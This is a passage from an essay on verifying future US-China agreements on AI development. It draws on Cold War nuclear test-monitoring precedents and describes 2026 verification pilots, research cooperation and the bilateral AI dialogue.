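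A law would also remove the veto that each American company has under a voluntary pledge, but it would not bind Chinese companies. If six of the ten developers in the example were American, a law that made them all pause would have the same result as a pledge with a threshold of six. The Americans would each get 2 and the foreign developers would each get 6. If the foreign developers' progress harmed the Americans, the Americans would each lose 2 instead. Amodei's waiting period is much milder than a pause, but if the American lead is still about six months, one wait could use up as much as a third to a half of it, and there would be another wait for each new generation of models.

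Congress could limit that danger by requiring the longest waits only if China adopts matching ones. But that would conflict with the demand, aired on Chinese state television, that binding American rules come first, and each government could end up waiting for the other to act.

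## Building and testing tools before an agreement exists

Either government can start research without waiting for the other. A laboratory can design a network tap, try it on its own machines and publish the results without a treaty. Early research could give leaders a tested tool when they suddenly want one, but the tool would help only if the other side were willing to use it.

### The case for starting early

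In *Proving the Negative*, a warning about AI verification, Daley (2026) recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban differed only on how many times a year each side could visit the other's territory to investigate suspicious tremors. Moscow offered two or three visits, but Washington wanted seven because seismometers outside the Soviet Union couldn't reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The talks failed, and that summer's treaty left underground testing legal. Better instruments might not have saved the wider ban, since powerful people in both countries wanted to keep testing. But the Cuban missile crisis had given Kennedy and Khrushchev a rare chance to agree on one, and detection methods weren't ready in time.

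A simple calculation shows how much a late start could matter for AI. Suppose each of the next ten years has a 10% chance of bringing an opening in which leaders would accept verified limits, and each opening lasts only for that year. Suppose also that the tools take three years to develop. If researchers start now, the tools are ready from the fourth year, and the chance of at least one opening in the seven remaining years is

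1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52.

If they start only when the first opening comes, they miss it and need another after the tools are ready. The chance of that is

(1 − 0.9⁷) − 7 · 0.1 · 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.19.

The first part is the chance that the first opening comes early enough to leave time to develop the tools. The second part removes the cases in which no other opening comes after the tools are ready.

| Time needed to develop the tools | Chance of having them at an opening if work starts now | If work starts at the first opening |
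|---|---|---|
| Three years | 52% | 19% |
| One year | 61% | 26% |
| A few weeks | 65% | 65% |

AI could move some of the work, such as improving zero-knowledge proofs, into the bottom row. Testing hardware in a working data center will probably take longer, and so will convincing a suspicious government of the results.

Scher and Thiergart showed that inspectors could replace much of the missing technology, so a late start would make an agreement more expensive but not impossible. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, and that verification tools would let them turn back on. The author isn't a specialist, but the reasoning is sound. A government whose data centers could keep serving customers during a pause would have much less to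 lose by agreeing to one.

Even a government that intends to race might want verification tools. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines that the United States has taken control of AGI development and recommends that the project include a team working on verification. The project's leaders might find out halfway through that they couldn't build AGI safely, and they would then need a way to stop without handing the lead to someone else.

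### Tools that one side builds alone

Research needs fewer consenting parties than deployment partly because it leaves out the other side, which may later refuse the tool for that reason. Dong's demand for jointly designed checks is an early sign of this. Joint design takes longer but may be worth the delay. In the example above, suppose one side builds a tool alone in three years and its rival has a 30% chance of accepting it. The chance of having an accepted tool at an opening is then 52% × 30%, or about 16%. If joint design takes five years but raises the chance of acceptance to 80%, the result is 41% × 80%, or about 33%. The tool built alone would be the better choice only if the rival had at least a 63% chance of accepting it.

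Research on verification can also become a substitute for restraint. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said it couldn't ratify an earlier limit on nuclear tests until verification improved. It also declined to negotiate a full ban, and it continued testing. Critics suspected that the demand for better verification was mainly a way to keep testing. AI companies and governments could likewise fund verification research while continuing to train new models, because a verification program costs very little compared with training the next model. The employees' July letter asked for tools but not a slowdown, so it is open to the same suspicion.

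But research displaces restraint only where restraint was otherwise likely. President Trump has called AI safety concerns a "hoax", according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents*. Canceling a few pilot projects wouldn't make him more willing to slow down. The suspicion that research displaces restraint would be easier to dismiss if funders said beforehand what they would agree to once a tool worked.

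### Seismometers in Kazakhstan, 1986

In May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismometers around each country's main nuclear test site. The physicist Thomas Cochran led the project for the American group, which funded its work with private donations. Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the academy and an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev, arranged it on the Soviet side. By July, seismologists from American universities were recording in Kazakhstan, at the first of three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site.

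They had no Soviet nuclear tests to record, because Gorbachev had halted testing the previous August. They measured the background noise and how well the local rock carried vibrations. The rock carried them very well, so stations inside the country could detect much smaller explosions than stations outside it. In September 1987 the two sides set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tons to calibrate the instruments.

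The quality of the rock also mattered for an old accusation. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration said that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. American analysts judged Soviet tests partly by their experience in Nevada, where the rock absorbs more of the vibration. As a rough illustration, suppose a bomb ten times as powerful adds 0.8 to the seismic magnitude, and Kazakhstan's rock adds 0.4 to the magnitude of every test. An analyst using the Nevada scale would overestimate each explosion by a factor of

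10^(0.4/0.8) ≈ 3.2,

and a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 470. Many seismologists already suspected an error of this kind, and the new measurements supported them.

Neither government fully cooperated. American officials put conditions on visas for the Soviet scientists who were supposed to work in Nevada. After the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, its officials made the Americans switch off their instruments during the tests. The US House of Representatives voted in August 1986 to stop funding most nuclear tests if the Soviet Union also stopped testing and accepted monitoring on its territory, but Congress dropped the measure before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik that October.

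### The Joint Verification Experiment, 1988

The governments then ran an experiment themselves. They disagreed about how to measure a test's power. The Americans preferred to bury a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast it shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. Soviet officials preferred seismometers, which can stay far from the bomb and so can't reveal anything about its design.

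In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded a nuclear bomb of roughly 100 to 150 kilotons at its own test site while the other's scientists measured the explosion. The first test was in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Both sides measured both explosions with buried cables and seismometers, so they could compare the two methods and each other's readings. Staff from each country's nuclear weapons program spent weeks at the rival's test site, which would have been hard to imagine a few years earlier.

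In June 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules for the 1974 treaty and its 1976 companion, neither of which the United States had ratified. The rules allowed each side to use buried cables at the other's tests above 50 kilotons and to record from seismic stations on the other's territory. The US Senate approved both treaties unanimously, and they took effect that December. By then the Soviet Union had carried out its last test, so the Americans never used the new rules on a Soviet explosion.

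### A mock warhead in Norway

In 2007 Britain and Norway began studying how inspectors could confirm that a country had dismantled a nuclear warhead without learning how the warhead was built. Britain has nuclear weapons and Norway doesn't, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help Norway acquire them, so the secrecy was a legal requirement as well as a military one.

Britain and Norway swapped roles in exercises in Norway in 2008 and 2009, with the Norwegians playing a nuclear-armed state and the British playing inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. The mock warhead contained radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, and the inspectors followed it through dismantlement using seals, tags and cameras. Engineers from both countries also designed an "information barrier", a detector that measures the radiation from a closed container but shows only a green or red light.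 VERTIC, a London verification nonprofit, observed the work. The partners later ran an exercise in Britain on admitting inspectors to a sensitive site.

No treaty followed, and no agreement yet requires a country to let foreign inspectors verify the dismantlement of its warheads. The research continued, and the United States and Sweden joined as partners.

### How much the thaw explains

All of these experiments needed political permission, and the one with the clearest result came when US-Soviet relations were improving fastest. The Americans reached Kazakhstan more than a year after Gorbachev took power, and without him they would not have been allowed in. By the summer of 1988 he and Reagan had signed the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles and begun talks on nuclear testing. Their foreign ministers signed the plan for the joint experiment at a summit in Moscow. Britain and Norway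 were on good terms, but no nuclear power was ready to put its warheads under inspection, so nobody used their results in a treaty.

The thaw doesn't explain everything, though. In 1986 the two governments were far apart on testing, yet a private group got instruments into one of the most secret parts of the Soviet Union. The joint experiment also dealt with an obstacle that better relations would not have removed. For years, the Reagan administration had refused to ratify the 1974 treaty without better measurements of how powerful Soviet tests were. The experiments probably didn't make leaders want an agreement, but the 1988 one helped determine what they could sign once they wanted one.

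A less famous project is better evidence for starting early. In 1976, an arms control conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up a group of seismologists from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries to design a worldwide system for detecting nuclear tests. The group kept meeting through the East-West tensions of the early 1980s and ran trial exchanges of data in 1984, 1991 and 1995. Diplomats negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996 and based its monitoring system on this work. The treaty has never taken effect, but about 300 of its monitoring stations and laboratories are in place, and the network detected all of North Korea's nuclear tests.

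### The AI pilots of 2026

Amodo dates the field of AI verification to a paper published in 2020, a month before OpenAI released GPT-3. Six years later, at least two companies are testing equipment on real machines. Amodo is piloting recomputation by combining its network taps with a method for checking a model's answers. It is also working on memory wipes and on what can be learned from a data center's power use.

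Lucid Computing has put its equipment on racks of NVIDIA's H100 chips inside a research cluster, where a red team, a group that plays the attacker, tries to defeat it. The red team has government funding and technical authority over the test plan, and it publishes the results even when a tool fails. Amodo's account of both projects omits which government funds the red team and who pays for Amodo's own pilot, two facts a foreign buyer would want to know.

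Lucid's arrangement is the more convincing of the two because the company can't choose easy tests or hide bad results. It is still much less convincing than the 1988 experiment, in which each side brought its own instruments. The Chinese government would have little reason to believe a red team that an American or allied government had paid for, and could fairly ask to send its own.

Both pilots also use American chips, and Amodo's rack uses NVIDIA's H200. Scott Bessent said in November that the H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under license, but that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they tried to build their own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A treaty would need tools that also work on Huawei's chips, and American engineers will find it hard to test such tools without Chinese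 help.

Amodo hopes that many more teams will design complete systems, each for a particular claim, so that governments have more than one plan to bring to a negotiation. For example, if Beijing objected to network taps because of what they might reveal, American negotiators could offer limits on traffic between racks instead.

### Research that rivals can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that no two countries' researchers collaborate more than those of the United States and China. In AI safety, China has been the United States' most frequent foreign partner since 2017, although American researchers write most of their papers without foreign co-authors.

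Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers in such work. It may make AI more capable everywhere, help one rival catch up with the other, expose sensitive information, or give a partner the chance to do harm. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, began as safety research but also made models much more useful. Tests of whether a model could help build a biological or nuclear weapon may reveal what a government knows about such weapons. A partner who helps build shared software could hide a back door in it.

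Verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be particularly suitable for rivals to work on together before they reach an agreement. Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of the locks that prevent an unauthorized nuclear detonation. Sharing it made sense because both countries were safer if neither had an accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the weapons.

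A network tap passes most of these tests easily, since it doesn't make anyone's model more capable. The remaining problem is that testing a tap exposes sensitive information. Engineers who test one in a working data center have to learn how its machines are connected, and a list of ways to defeat the tap also shows people how to cheat. Lucid's practice of publishing its failures helps cheaters in this way, but keeping them secret would be worse, because a rival that found a flaw by itself could keep quiet and exploit it later.

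An AI version of the 1988 experiment could avoid much of the exposure. Each country could train a small model on public data in its own data center, using machines that hold no commercial secrets, while both countries used their instruments to try to determine what the chips were doing. Some runs could include deliberate cheating. The two countries could then compare readings of the same events without learning anything about each other's best models.

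The 2025 paper's 22 authors all worked at Western institutions, so it gave one side's view of what both sides could safely share. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that organizes dialogues between Western and Chinese scientists, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has Chinese, American and European co-authors. They discuss how to turn broad aims into checkable claims, and divide the methods into three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They also consider what would make research and development "mutually trusted", and say that practical arrangements need more testing and the involvement of governments and companies.

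This doesn't mean that either government agrees, but the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet academy didn't speak for their governments either. Unlike those two groups in 1986, the AI researchers have not yet installed anything. Saad Siddiqui and Sören Mindermann worked on both this paper and the 2025 one, so the two papers aren't fully independent evidence that verification is a good subject for cooperation.

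### The US–China dialogue

Official talks have moved slowly. The US and Chinese governments first discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue under the next US administration. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to staffing, since generalists ran the channel without support from technical agencies.

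After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese government announced a new AI dialogue, while Washington at first issued no statement. By September, AI had become part of the trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place during a round of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

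Around the same time, Bessent proposed that the two countries warn each other of AI incidents that might threaten national security. An incident reported shortly before showed the need. According to TechSpot, American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the spring because an intelligence report, repeating a chatbot's false claim about the cargo, suggested that the ship was carrying material for a nuclear weapons program.

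Trump and Xi accepted the idea at their summit in Washington later that week, agreeing to a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next meeting due by November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both on China's behalf. But Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

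The announced agenda doesn't include verification research. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the November round of the dialogue had taken place. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

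The warning channel requires very little prior coordination, but it relies on each country to report its own accidents. A government might keep quiet about an embarrassing one, and a rival might not believe that an attack by an AI system was accidental. Proving it was an accident would require records both sides could trust, which is a problem for verification researchers to solve. The exchange of testing methods could be useful too. One claim Amodo hopes to make provable is that a data center is running a model that has passed certain tests, but such a proof would mean little to Beijing unless it accepted the tests.

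If the governments added verification research, it's unclear who would run it. The weapons laboratories of 1988 had the expertise and worked for their governments, but Asia Society finds that in AI today the people with the expertise seldom have the authority. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the US Commerce Department, has the most experience testing advanced models but no power to regulate them. The White House forced out the center's new director in April after four days because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told the center to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. The Treasury leads the dialogue with a small staff and little background in AI. China has no agency with clear power to evaluate the most advanced models. Asia Society expects progress to take at least one or two years.

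### Third countries

A country without a leading AI company might do some of this work sooner. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (September 2026) proposes Australia. An Australian inspector would have no domestic company to favor, and Australia has no advanced AI program that could use what the inspector learned. Australia also has about 160 data centers and 90 more in development, and the government could pay to test verification equipment there under working conditions. It already runs 21 stations and laboratories for the nuclear test ban's monitoring network, the third most of any country.

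The article concedes that Beijing is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral, so it proposes Australia as a contributor to an international body. It also credits Australia with rescuing the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 by taking the text to the UN General Assembly when India was blocking it in Geneva. That was a diplomatic success, but it couldn't bring the treaty into force. The missing ratifications include India's, as well as those of the United States and China, which had supported the text.

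Third countries would probably be more useful hosting tests than building tools. A host could put American and Chinese chips in the same building and let teams from both countries attack the same equipment, which neither country is likely to allow at home. A joint test might need a license under American export rules, because in November the Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad.

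A neutral builder would have to overcome the distrust created by Crypto AG, a Swiss company that for decades sold encryption machines to more than a hundred countries. Many of them trusted it because Switzerland was neutral. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company and rigged many of the machines so they could read the messages. A government that remembers this will want to take a neutral country's device apart before relying on it. Sweden's seismologists had an easier task because every country could install its own instruments and compare its readings with everyone else's.
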